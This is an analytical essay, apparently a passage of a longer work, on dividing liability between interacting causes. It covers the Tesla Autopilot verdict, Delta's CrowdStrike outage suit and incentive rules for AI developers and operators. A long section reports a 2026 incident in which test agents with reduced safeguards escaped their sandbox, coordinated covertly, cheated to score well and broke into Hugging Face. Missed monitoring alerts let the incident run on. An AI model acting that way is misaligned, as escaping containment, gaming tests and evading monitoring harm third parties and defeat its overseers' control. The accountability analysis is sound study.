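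The *Restatement (Third)* also treats factual cause as a matter of yes or no, yet it lists the strength of the causal connection among the factors for assigning shares. These two positions are mostly consistent, because the commentary explains strength in terms of how remote the connection was, when each person acted, and how closely the harm matched the risks that the person had created. These considerations belong to the second step, scope of liability, and don't measure amounts of causation.

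The philosopher Alex Kaiserman disagrees with Wright. In *Partial Liability* (2017), he argues that causes can contribute to a loss to different degrees, and that defendants should be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed. He bases this on corrective justice, the idea that the law of civil wrongs exists to make people repair the losses they wrongfully cause, so someone who contributed little would have little to repair. This principle would undermine joint and several liability and the decision in *Athey*, where the defendants paid for the whole loss although the victim's weak back had contributed to it.

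Kaiserman's position is most plausible when contributions have a common unit. If three people push a car over a cliff and one pushes twice as hard as each of the others, it is natural to say that he contributed more. The position is harder to apply to the last 90 hours of the outage, for the reasons Lewontin and Sober gave. Someone who accepts that causation has degrees could still support joint and several liability, because an innocent hospital may deserve protection from the contractor's insolvency more than a careless vendor does.

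Strassfeld takes a middle position. He begins with a practical difficulty in *strict liability*, a rule some people propose for AI developers that makes a party pay without proof of carelessness. If a manufacturer is strictly liable for a faulty car and the driver was careless, a jury has no fault on the manufacturer's side to compare with the driver's. In a 1978 case, the Supreme Court of California mentioned the complaint that dividing liability in this situation meant comparing apples and oranges, and one of its judges thought it was more like comparing a quart of milk with a metal bar three feet long.

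Some writers proposed comparing causation instead. By 1992, at least sixteen states let juries do so in some or all cases, either alone or together with fault. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act uses the combined approach, and its official comment calls degrees of fault and closeness of causation "inextricably mixed".

Critics of this approach say that ranking necessary causes is nonsense, since the harm required all of them. Strassfeld replies that "A was a more important cause than B" has too many meanings rather than none. He examines five meanings and finds faults in all of them. He thinks the best method combines the Uniform Act's mixed inquiry with a comparison of imagined cases, in which we remove each cause in turn and consider how closely the result resembles what happened. In the outage, removing the weak backups leaves a loss of 10 and removing the AI failure leaves none, so the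 AI failure might count as slightly more important.

But that only ranks the causes. Strassfeld doesn't believe anyone can build a precise system for measuring causal shares, and says rough justice may be the best available. His argument may justify a jury in saying that one party contributed more, but it doesn't support a figure as exact as 33%.

### Benavides v Tesla

A federal jury in Miami chose that figure in August 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

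Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains that McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant. The jury still assigned him 67% of the responsibility and Tesla 33%.

#### From 33% to $243 million

Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability for negligence, so Tesla owed only its own share of the compensatory damages, which make up for the victims' losses. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the amounts against Tesla, and dividing them by 0.33 gives the full awards:

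| | Full compensatory award | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | about $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | about $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | about $129 million | $42.6 million |

Under joint and several liability, the victims could have sought the whole $129 million from Tesla, probably with a deduction for McGee's settlement. Instead, they had to rely on that settlement for the other 67%.

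The jury also awarded $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. The 33% share did not apply to this sum, and the two amounts add up to the $243 million reported in headlines.

The percentage still affects the argument about whether the punitive damages are excessive. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber and other business groups filed in support of Tesla, calls the punitive award almost five times the compensatory damages. That is correct for the $42.6 million that Tesla owes, but the punitive award is only about one and a half times the full $129 million. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three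 times the compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million if the court used Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. If it used the full amount, the limit would be about $387 million and would not reduce the punitive damages.

#### The appeal

In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. She said that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the case was still pending in autumn 2026. Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness caused the collision, rather than any defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence to find that defects contributed and that the Autopilot feature had misled McGee about the car's safety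 (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

#### What the 33% measures

Jurors don't have to explain their percentages, so nobody can be sure what this one means, but it probably doesn't measure causal contribution. The victims' lawyers said the car should have had a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. If any of these would have prevented the crash, its absence was a but-for cause of the whole harm, and so was McGee's search for his phone. The Shapley value would then give each cause half. Every possible division falls within the attribution bounds, including the jury's 67 and 33.

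Fault better explains the 33%. Florida's statute requires courts to enter judgment according to each party's percentage of fault, and jurors could reasonably have thought that McGee, who took his eyes off the road, behaved worse than a company that left out some safety features. They may also have considered how directly his actions led to the crash, since he was pressing the accelerator. The 33% is therefore probably a judgement about fault, perhaps with some allowance for causal closeness, rather than a finding that Autopilot was one third of the cause.

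The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the consequences of McGee's driving. If the appeal judges agree and treat this as a failure to prove factual cause, Tesla would not be liable at all, however badly it behaved, because the case would never reach the fourth step, where its 33% share could be reduced.

The victims' claim that Autopilot misled McGee raises a different problem for the percentages. If Tesla's marketing made him think he could safely look away, Tesla caused some of the carelessness behind his 67%. As with the AI failure that made a clinic's pipe freeze, the shares then depend on whether we imagine removing the earlier cause alone or along with its effects. A jury that thought McGee would have kept his eyes on the road in an ordinary car might reasonably have given Tesla more than 33%.

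The same percentages would also have led to a different result if McGee had been the one injured. In most states, a driver who was 67% responsible would recover nothing from Tesla, even if the jury found the company 33% responsible. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver, according to Marquette University Law School.

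## Software and AI failures that depended on weak systems

The jurors in the Tesla trial could not compare the crash with one in which the same driver used a different car. A faulty update that reaches many companies on the same day is closer to an experiment, because companies with a particular weakness can be compared with companies without it.

### CrowdStrike and Delta Air Lines

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon security software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* gives an estimated cost of $5.4 billion. The fault was an ordinary programming error, not an AI failure, but the harm to each customer depended partly on the customer's own systems.

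Delta Air Lines suffered more from the CrowdStrike outage than any other American carrier. It cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, affecting more than a million customers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). United Airlines cancelled about 1,500.

Delta says the outage cost it at least $500 million. In a filing to regulators, Delta Air Lines (2024) estimated that it had lost $380 million in revenue and spent an extra $170 million, but saved $50 million on fuel for flights that never left. Subtracting the fuel is right because Delta would have bought it in a normal week. The total covers only Delta's loss, not the passengers' wasted time, and some of the revenue Delta lost went to competitors. Fortune (2024) reported that JetBlue raised its revenue forecast partly because it had carried customers whose flights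 other airlines had cancelled.

CrowdStrike and Microsoft replied that Delta's recovery was slow because its systems were outdated and it had refused their help. They also said other airlines relied more heavily on the same technology but suffered less.

#### What happened at other airlines

FlightGlobal gives cancellations for 21 July, two days after the update. Southwest and Alaska did not use CrowdStrike, according to Fortune (2024).

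| Airline | Received the update? | Flights cancelled on 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | Yes | More than a third |
| United | Yes | 9% |
| American | Yes | About 2% |
| Southwest and Alaska | No | Relatively few throughout |

Southwest and Alaska show roughly how airlines fared without the update that triggered the failures. Their experience is good evidence that the update passes the but-for test, since nothing else was grounding airlines across the country that weekend.

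United and American faced the same trigger as Delta but recovered faster. Travel Weekly's *Why the CrowdStrike crash hit Delta harder* reports that American had largely recovered by the first evening and cancelled only 51 mainline flights the next day. Webster (2024), in *Southwest’s crisis 2 years ago should have been a warning to Delta*, reports that Delta did not return to normal until 25 July, four days after most other major carriers. American's recovery looks less impressive when measured by punctuality, because it delayed 43% of its flights on 21 July.

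Delta was vulnerable partly because of its crew-tracking program. CIO Dive reported that Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, acknowledged the program could not handle the number of changes that followed the shutdown. Planes and computers were available again, but Delta could not match the planes with pilots and flight attendants. The program had apparently worked well enough on ordinary days, so its weakness did little harm until the update.

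If Delta would have cancelled as many flights as United with a recovery as good as United's, the update alone would have caused 1,500 cancellations and the interaction would account for the other 5,500. That is a big assumption. Bastian said Delta depended on Windows more than other airlines did, and ITPro reports that its staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say competitors relied on their products more than Delta did. If Bastian is right, Delta cancelled more flights than United partly because the update crashed more of its computers. If a well-prepared Delta would still have cancelled 3,000 flights, for example, the interaction would account for only 4,000.

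An investigator could settle much of this from Delta's own records of when each group of computers came back online, when the crew program caught up, and how many flights Delta cancelled in between because it could not find a crew.

#### Which part can a court divide?

The first hours of disruption are divisible. All three big carriers that received the update had to stop flying for a while, however good their crew software was, so Delta's weakness made no difference to that part. The extra days are indivisible, because they needed both the update and the slow recovery. Taking United as the comparison, the figures are:

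| | CrowdStrike's update | Delta's slow recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellations it would cause alone | 1,500 | 0 |
| Attribution bounds | 1,500–7,000 (21–100%) | 0–5,500 (0–79%) |
| Shapley value | 4,250 (61%) | 2,750 (39%) |

If every cancelled flight cost Delta the same amount, the update would account for $107 million of its $500 million loss, and responsibility for the other $393 million would be open to dispute. The cost per flight probably varied, since a passenger stranded for three days needs more hotel nights than one who gets home the next morning.

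Dividing the loss by date, with CrowdStrike paying for the first day or two and Delta bearing the rest, is not neutral. It makes Delta bear all of the loss that depended on both CrowdStrike's faulty update and Delta's weak systems. Delta's demand for its entire loss is the opposite extreme, since it assigns all of that part to CrowdStrike.

The refused help raises a separate issue because it came after the update. Courts usually don't compensate a claimant for losses it could reasonably have avoided once the harm had begun. According to Fortune (2024), CrowdStrike said its chief executive contacted Bastian and got no answer, while Bastian said the company had offered only free consulting advice. Even if its version is correct, CrowdStrike would also have to show how many flights its engineers could have saved. They might have restarted computers sooner without helping to fix the crew program.

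#### Who was careless?

Delta's lawsuit alleges that CrowdStrike barely tested the update and sent it to everybody at once instead of in stages (CRN, *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*). Delta also says that CrowdStrike forced the update through even though Delta had not turned on automatic updates (ITPro, *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit*). If so, Delta had little chance to prevent the crash. Reason Foundation's *Airlines should learn from CrowdStrike outage* argues that prevention was nearly impossible for the airlines but that recovery was largely up to them.

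The argument against Delta is that it should have foreseen the problem. Webster compares Delta with Southwest, whose crew scheduling had collapsed after a winter storm in December 2022. Triggers as different as a storm and a software update can force an airline to rearrange thousands of crews at once. Better crew software would have protected Delta against several such triggers, which strengthens the case that Delta should have bought it.

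A faster recovery might have prevented 79% of Delta's cancellations, but that figure is not Delta's share of the fault. The distinction matters in Georgia, where Delta sued, because a claimant who is 50% or more responsible cannot recover damages for negligence. A jury could reasonably accept the 79% and still find CrowdStrike mostly at fault if it thought that failing to test an update was much worse than running old crew software.

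#### The rulings so far

No court has yet decided how to divide the loss. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue claims including gross negligence and computer trespass, but dismissed a fraud claim about what CrowdStrike had said before the outage. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) presents the ruling as a success for Delta, but the headline of Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* presents it as a defeat.

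The ruling addressed whether Delta's allegations would be enough if they were true. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports that the judge noted Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. That is a but-for claim about the update, and Delta still has to prove it. CrowdStrike argues that its contract with Delta caps the damages, so the result may depend more on the contract than on how much each company contributed to the cancellations. In its filing for the quarter to April 2026, CrowdStrike said the two sides were still gathering evidence from each other.

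Other cases have ended, or moved on, for reasons that have nothing to do with how much difference each company made:

| Dispute | Result | Reason or scope |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers against CrowdStrike | Dismissed in June 2025, and upheld on appeal in May 2026 | Federal airline law overrides such claims under state law |
| Shareholders against CrowdStrike | Dismissed in January 2026 | The case concerned statements to investors |
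| Passengers against Delta | Some claims revived in January 2026 | The case concerns Delta's duties to its customers |
| US Department of Transportation's investigation of Delta | Closed by June 2026 | Delta had given prompt refunds and adequate help |

A court dismissed the passengers' claims (CrowdStrike, 2025), and the Fifth Circuit (2026) agreed, because of a law meant to stop states from regulating airline services. The result could mislead a reader who didn't know that reason, since CrowdStrike's update might still have caused all of the passengers' delays.

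### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its AI models could find and exploit security flaws, with their usual safeguards reduced. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

The models were running as *agents*, programs that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through an improvised message board and about 700 took part in the intrusion. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no sign of tampering with its public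 models and datasets.

Most of what is known about the incident comes from OpenAI, the company with the most to lose. In August, it published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and a longer technical report. On the same day, two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a review of how the agents had behaved, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The reviewers worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July (Fortune, 2026). As Nguyen and colleagues point out, the review did not assess how effective the safeguards were, how far the intrusion went, or how well OpenAI investigated it, and anybody apportioning blame would need all three assessments.

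#### Testing each cause

At least seven factors contributed, or may have contributed, to the intrusion into Hugging Face that began on about 10 July. For each row, the comparison case is the same week without that factor.

| Candidate cause | Who controlled it | Would the intrusion have happened without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the tests after a security breach | OpenAI | Almost certainly not that week |
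| Testing without the usual safeguards | OpenAI | Less likely, on OpenAI's later tests |
| Not monitoring the agents' reasoning | OpenAI | Probably not, if staff had acted on an alert |
| The models' willingness to break rules | OpenAI, through training | No, but nobody knows which training would have changed it |
| Flaws in a supplier's software | The supplier | Perhaps, if only one flaw had been missing |
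| Credentials and an application that others left exposed | Users of other services | Unknown |
| Flaws in Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face | Not by the same route |

The restart is the easiest cause to test. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that someone or something had compromised a software service inside its research network. It made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. If it had not resumed them, these agents would not have been running on 10 July. But running the same tests a month later might have led to the same result, so a pause would have prevented the intrusion only if OpenAI had used the time to find out what the agents were doing.

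After the incident, OpenAI tested the effect of the missing safeguards by measuring how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. It found that the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The number of agents matters too. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1% chance of trying, at least one would almost certainly try. Reducing each agent's chance to 0.01% would lower the chance that any of them tried to 11%. But if each agent started with a 50% chance, a hundredfold reduction would still leave a 99.8% chance that at least one tried. The real agents were not independent, since they copied and encouraged one another, so this calculation only illustrates why a hundredfold reduction might or might not have been enough.

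It is unclear whether monitoring would have prevented the breach. OpenAI says the system it now uses to read the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But that claim is about the improved monitoring OpenAI had by August, which it may not have been able to switch on in July. An alert also helps only if somebody responds. Nguyen and colleagues report that a monitoring tool raised an alert in late June, but staff advised that there was no need to stop the tests. In the technical report, OpenAI claims only that its usual guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe, which is easier to show than that they would have stopped it.

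The flaws in the supplier's software resemble the two fires because there was more than one. OpenAI had given the agents access to the software so that they could install what they needed, and the agents found ways to misuse it. When OpenAI repaired the service in early July, the agents found another way within days. Fixing any one flaw might therefore have achieved little, but fixing all of them would probably have kept the agents inside. The flaws would also not have mattered if OpenAI had denied the agents access to the software.

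Outside OpenAI, some people had left Hugging Face credentials where anyone could find them, and the agents used these while getting into Hugging Face. The agents also took over an application run by a customer of another cloud company. Nobody has shown that the agents needed the application, or that they would have stopped trying without the credentials.

Hugging Face's systems had flaws that were apparently unknown to anyone until the agents found them. But its defences also limited the harm, so a report that lists the company only as a contributor would be incomplete. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI got in touch to have credentials revoked, Hugging Face had already revoked them.

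#### Why no percentage follows

Seven causes that may each be present or absent make 128 combinations, and investigators have observed only the one that happened. OpenAI's later experiments provide some information about a few others, but they measure how often a model misbehaves in a test, not how much harm reaches another company.

More evidence would help establish which causes mattered, but if several were necessary, dividing blame for the intrusion between them would still require a rule. Splitting it equally between the seven rows gives OpenAI four sevenths, or 57%, while splitting it equally between the four groups that controlled them gives OpenAI 25%. The harm also has no obvious unit, because counting copied files, days of repair work or lost trust would produce different totals.

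#### Misbehaving models or bad management?

OpenAI's account emphasises the models' *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers want. It identifies four patterns: cheating to score well, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. OpenAI also accepts that it should have had more safeguards and that staff should have responded to early warnings.

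One of OpenAI's findings connects the models' behaviour to the design of the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that could not succeed honestly apparently kept looking for other ways. OpenAI also found that cheating had increased during earlier training, which had rewarded some of it.

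Nguyen and colleagues reject this emphasis. They regard words such as "rogue" and "misaligned" as a distraction from decisions that people made, and describe the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards for which a company can answer. Their evidence is a sequence of missed opportunities lasting 64 days:

- 26 May: an internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but stops nothing.
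- 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff advise against stopping the test.
- 5–7 July: OpenAI finds a serious compromise of the software service, partly repairs it, and restarts the tests.
- 10–13 July: the agents break into Hugging Face.
- 20–29 July: OpenAI confirms that its models were responsible, shuts down the research models three days later, and finds a last copy still running on 29 July.

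The two sides mostly agree about these events, because Nguyen and colleagues took much of the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. The two sides disagree about which comparison to make. One research model did most of the damage, while another model in the same tests did less, so differences between models help explain which one broke in. The safeguards experiment instead changed the conditions and found far less misbehaviour with ordinary protections. Both comparisons are informative, because the model and the safeguards can both help explain the same failure.

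Nguyen and colleagues have the better starting point for assigning responsibility. An AI system cannot be liable, so if the models misbehaved, responsibility falls to the people who trained and supervised them. But Nguyen and colleagues overstate their case when they claim that no evidence suggests the agents were uncontrollable. Although OpenAI could switch the agents off once it decided to, it had failed to contain them while they ran, and they had repeatedly escaped an environment that it had tested and believed secure.

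OpenAI says the leaders who handled the breach on 5 July did not realise what the message board meant, although another team had seen it in May. Those leaders deserve relatively little blame if it depends on what they believed, but the company deserves much more if it depends on what its staff collectively knew.

#### Obstacles to a lawsuit

Hugging Face has not sued. Its head, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that it would not take legal action "at this time", though he wanted a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes. If it did sue, it would face difficulties that the victim of a human burglar would not.

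In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil first imagines an OpenAI employee breaking into Hugging Face's servers to cheat on an internal exercise. As the employer, OpenAI would have to pay even if it had carefully chosen, trained and supervised that person. AI agents are not employees or legal persons, so this rule does not cover them. The main American law against hacking applies to those who "intentionally" enter a computer without permission, and Weil thinks its drafters had only humans in mind.

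A claimant would therefore have to prove that people at OpenAI were negligent. Weil expected that to be difficult, since nobody has settled what reasonable care requires when testing such a model, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. He wrote in July, when OpenAI's precautions did not look obviously careless. The missed warnings that OpenAI disclosed in August strengthen the case for negligence. Weil would prefer strict liability to any test of negligence.

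The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports the views of two other law professors. Ryan Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed, because prosecutors would have to show at least recklessness, which he describes as going ahead while substantially certain that a crime would follow. Matthew Tokson does not think courts are ready to attribute a guilty state of mind to a non-human. He thinks a civil case about whether the design met a proper standard of care is more viable, but notes that an agent escaping a test and hacking strangers has no precedent.

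Calo adds that the lack of precedent can help only the first defendant. A company facing a similar claim next year could hardly say that nobody had foreseen the danger. Anthropic, another AI developer, had disclosed on 30 July that three of its models broke into three websites during tests.

If a court did find OpenAI negligent, the company might try to reduce the damages it owed by blaming the supplier, the exposed credentials and Hugging Face's own flaws. Like the vendor in the outage example, it would need to show that somebody should have fixed these weaknesses, which is hard for flaws that nobody had known about. The exposed credentials would give it a stronger argument, but the people who exposed them may be hard to identify and unable to pay.

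#### The official investigations

By early November 2026, according to Nguyen and colleagues, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida had opened inquiries into the incident. These bodies can demand documents that outside researchers have not seen, such as the messages in which staff decided to continue after the June alert. Such evidence could greatly improve the but-for test for OpenAI's decisions. It would help less in assessing the supplier or Hugging Face unless the investigators also requested their records.

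### Small failures as evidence about large ones

Neither case is strong evidence about catastrophes, because both stayed contained. Delta's passengers could book seats on other airlines, and engineers could restart its computers because electricity and telephones still worked. If a failure disabled competitors, telephones and power at once, the combined loss could be far larger than anyone would predict from Delta's cancellations. Investigators would also have no unaffected company for comparison.

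The Hugging Face incident stayed small partly because the agents were seeking only test answers. Weil calls that narrow aim the only barrier that held once OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and the agents had escaped. He gives too little credit to Hugging Face, which detected the agents and revoked the stolen credentials. But agents with a broader aim might choose a target that couldn't detect them or revoke credentials.

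## Setting duties before an AI disaster

A court's division of the 100 lost in October only moves money between the hospital and the vendor. But the rule they expect a court to use next time can change what they spend on precautions now, and a rule that divides past losses fairly may give them poor incentives to prevent new ones.

A numerical example shows the difficulty. The vendor, from here on the *developer*, could prevent the AI failure at a cost of 70. The hospital network, the *operator*, could repair its backups at a cost of 50, but an AI failure would then still cause losses of 10. The example assumes that the losses fall on patients, who can't prevent them, and that the AI failure is certain unless the developer prevents it.

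| Who acts | Spent on precautions | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Developer only | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Operator only | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Both | 120 | 0 | 120 |

The cheapest outcome is for the operator to repair its backups and the developer to do nothing.

### When fair shares stop anybody from acting

If both parties know that a court will split any loss 55 to 45, as the Shapley value did, the developer would have to spend 70 to avoid paying 55. The operator would pay 45 if it did nothing, but 54.5 if it acted, because it would spend 50 and still owe 45% of the remaining loss of 10. So neither acts, and patients lose 100.

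Many other splits fail in the same way. The developer acts only if its share is above 70%, and the operator only if its own share is above about 56%, so neither acts when the developer's share is between about 44% and 70%. Each would pay the full cost of its precaution but receive only part of the saving.

If the developer is liable for everything, it will spend 70 to avoid paying 100, unless it lowers the total to 60 by paying the operator 50 to repair the backups and covering the remaining 10. If the operator is liable for everything, it repairs the backups without an agreement, and the total is again 60.

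The 55–45 split could also work if the developer and operator struck a deal. Sound backups would cut the developer's bill from 55 to 5.5, so it could offer the operator 20 towards the repair and leave both better off. Liability shares therefore matter most where such deals are impractical. A developer with thousands of customers can't easily inspect all their backups, and a power company may have no contract with the developer whose AI agent disrupts its grid.

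### Carelessness and empty pockets

Under a negligence rule, a party pays only if it was careless. Economists usually consider a party careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the loss it prevented. When causes interact, a court can't apply this test to one party without knowing or assuming what the other did. Preventing the AI failure costs 70. If the backups are weak, prevention avoids a loss of 100, so the developer is careless to skip it. If they are sound, it avoids a loss of only 10, and the developer is right to skip it.

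A court that looked for the cheapest combination of precautions would require only the repair. The operator would then spend 50 on it, because neglecting it would mean owing the whole loss of 100. But a court might instead judge each party against what the other actually did. If neither had acted, it would find both careless, and if it then split the loss 55 to 45, each would pay less than its precaution would have cost. A regulator who required both precautions, because each sounds reasonable by itself, would bring the total cost to 120, which is more than the 100 lost if neither party acts.

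*Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation* (Van Velthoven and Van Wijck, 2009) reports a more general result by the economists Kornhauser and Revesz. If courts set the standards of care at the cheapest combination, a negligence rule gives efficient incentives under joint liability, but not if each careless party pays only a fraction of the damages.

Insolvency weakens all these rules. Suppose the AI failure has a one-in-ten chance of happening, and would cause a loss of 1,000 if the backups are weak and 100 if they are sound. The average losses are still 100 and 10. But a developer with assets worth 300 can pay no more than that, so its average payment is at most 30. Full liability therefore gives it too little incentive to spend 70 on prevention, or even 50 on somebody else's backups.

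Under joint and several liability, the operator would have to cover the 700 the developer could not pay. Its expected cost would be 70, so it would spend 50 to repair the backups. It would leave them weak under several-only liability, because it would owe only 450, an expected cost of 45. If the disaster then happened, patients would not receive 250 of the 550 the developer owed them.

Compulsory insurance is another remedy. An insurer that had to cover the whole loss would charge the developer about 100 if the backups were weak and 10 if they were sound, so spending 50 on the repair would save the developer 90 in premiums. This works only if the insurer can check the backups and has enough money to pay the claims.

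### Charging each party for the difference it made

Van Velthoven and Van Wijck, whose paper Leiden University hosts, drop the assumption that payments must add up to the loss. Under their rule, each careless party pays for the risk it added, given what the other party did. For two careless parties, A and B, and a harm of fixed size H, A pays

H × (p_A + α) / (p₀ + p_A + p_B + α).

Here p₀ is the background risk, p_A and p_B are the risks that each party's carelessness adds by itself, and α is the interaction. B's payment follows the same formula, with p_B in the numerator. The rule also covers cases where carelessness changes the size of the harm. If neither party acts in the outage example, the developer pays 100 and the operator pays 90. The patients receive 100, and a third party, such as the government or a special fund, keeps the other 90. When causes do less harm together than separately,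 the payments don't cover the full harm, and the fund makes up the difference.

If the risks are additive, the rule always gives efficient incentives, and the payments and the background share add up to the loss. Each party's expected payment then depends only on its own conduct, so it takes care whenever care costs less than the harm it prevents.

If the risks reinforce each other, the result depends on how much each party saves by being careless. The saving may be less than the harm its carelessness does when the other party is careful, more than the harm it does when the other is careless too, or somewhere between. With two parties, this gives nine combinations. Eight of them have one *equilibrium*, a pair of choices that neither party would change by itself, and it is efficient. The ninth, where both savings are in the middle range, has two equilibria, and only one is efficient.

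The outage example belongs to this ninth case. If the operator repairs its backups, it will prefer spending 50 to paying 90, and the developer will do nothing and pay 10, for a total of 60. If the developer instead prevents the failure, it will prefer spending 70 to paying 100, and the operator will have no reason to repair anything, for a total of 70. Both totals are lower than the 100 lost under the 55–45 split, because the rule charges each party for the full difference it makes.

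#### Where the efficiency result fails

The result holds only if the parties act independently and at the same time. But fragilities often come first, which gives their owners an advantage. If an operator visibly neglects its backups before the developer decides what to do, the developer faces a bill of 100. The developer spends 70 to avoid it, and the operator spends nothing, even though its repair would have been cheaper.

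A more forgiving version of the rule makes whoever acts first liable only for the harm that their carelessness would cause by itself. Weak backups cause no harm by themselves, so an operator that neglected them early would never pay. If preventing the AI failure cost 120 instead of 70, the developer would let it happen and pay the 100, although repairing the backups would have reduced the total to 60.

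Parties who cooperate can take too much precaution. Suppose prevention costs 120, and the repair costs 95 but still leaves a loss of 10. Accepting the full loss of 100 is then cheapest. But two parties who would together owe 190 for that loss will agree to make the repair and pay the remaining 10, spending 105 in total. Van Velthoven and Van Wijck therefore prefer joint liability for parties who act together, since the pair then pays for the loss exactly once. Developers and hospitals usually have a contract, so this exception could apply to many AI systems.

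The rule is also hard on careless victims. The paper's example is *Badger v The Ministry of Defence*, about a man who smoked, worked with asbestos and died of lung cancer. The paper puts his risk at 15% with both exposures, 3% without the asbestos, 6.5% if he had given up smoking at 40, and 1.3% with both precautions. Under the rule, the ministry should pay 80% of the loss, as the court ordered, but his widow should receive only about 35% and the fund should keep the other 45%.

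That follows from the model, but it is hard to defend to the widow unless the threat of lower damages makes people stop smoking. Van Velthoven and Van Wijck leave the deterrent effect of liability law to later research and accept that it may be limited.

### Who should carry the duty?

If there is only one hospital and one AI failure, the operator's precaution is cheaper. But a single software fix protects every customer, and a good backup protects its owner against failures from any source. The next table uses the same prices and assumes that every failure hits every hospital.

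| | Do nothing | Prevent every failure | Repair every backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hospital, 1 failure | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| 10 hospitals, 1 failure | 1,000 | 70 | 600 |
| 1 hospital, 3 failures from different sources | 300 | 210 | 80 |
| 10 hospitals, 10 failures from different sources | 10,000 | 700 | 1,500 |

The case for imposing duties on developers is strongest for systems with many users, and on operators where floods, criminals and other suppliers could cause the same outage as an AI failure.

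#### Strict liability for developers

Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. People who do these things are strictly liable because the activities stay dangerous even with reasonable care. He thinks the Hugging Face intrusion is a good example of this danger. He argues that a developer that has to pay for all the harm will look for the cheapest place to reduce the risk.

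That argument works if the developer can take precautions where they are cheapest. If that means improving the operator's backups, the developer must be able to pay for them and check the work. An operator that never pays for an outage also has less reason to maintain its backups. A court could restore the incentive by reducing the developer's liability when the operator was careless, but the two would then share liability again, with the risk that neither acts.

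Weil also considers holding companies liable for their AI systems as they are for their employees. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who handles customers too roughly at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. By the same reasoning, a developer would be liable for an AI system that broke the law to complete its task, but probably not for one pursuing a goal it had learned in training that its developers did not intend. This rule would exempt some of the failures people fear most, whereas strict liability would cover both kinds of failure.

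He recommends compulsory insurance for harms larger than a developer's assets, starting when the company first uses a model internally or even earlier. Some risks are too large or too correlated to insure, so he also wants courts to award punitive damages after smaller accidents, in proportion to the uninsurable risk the developer took.

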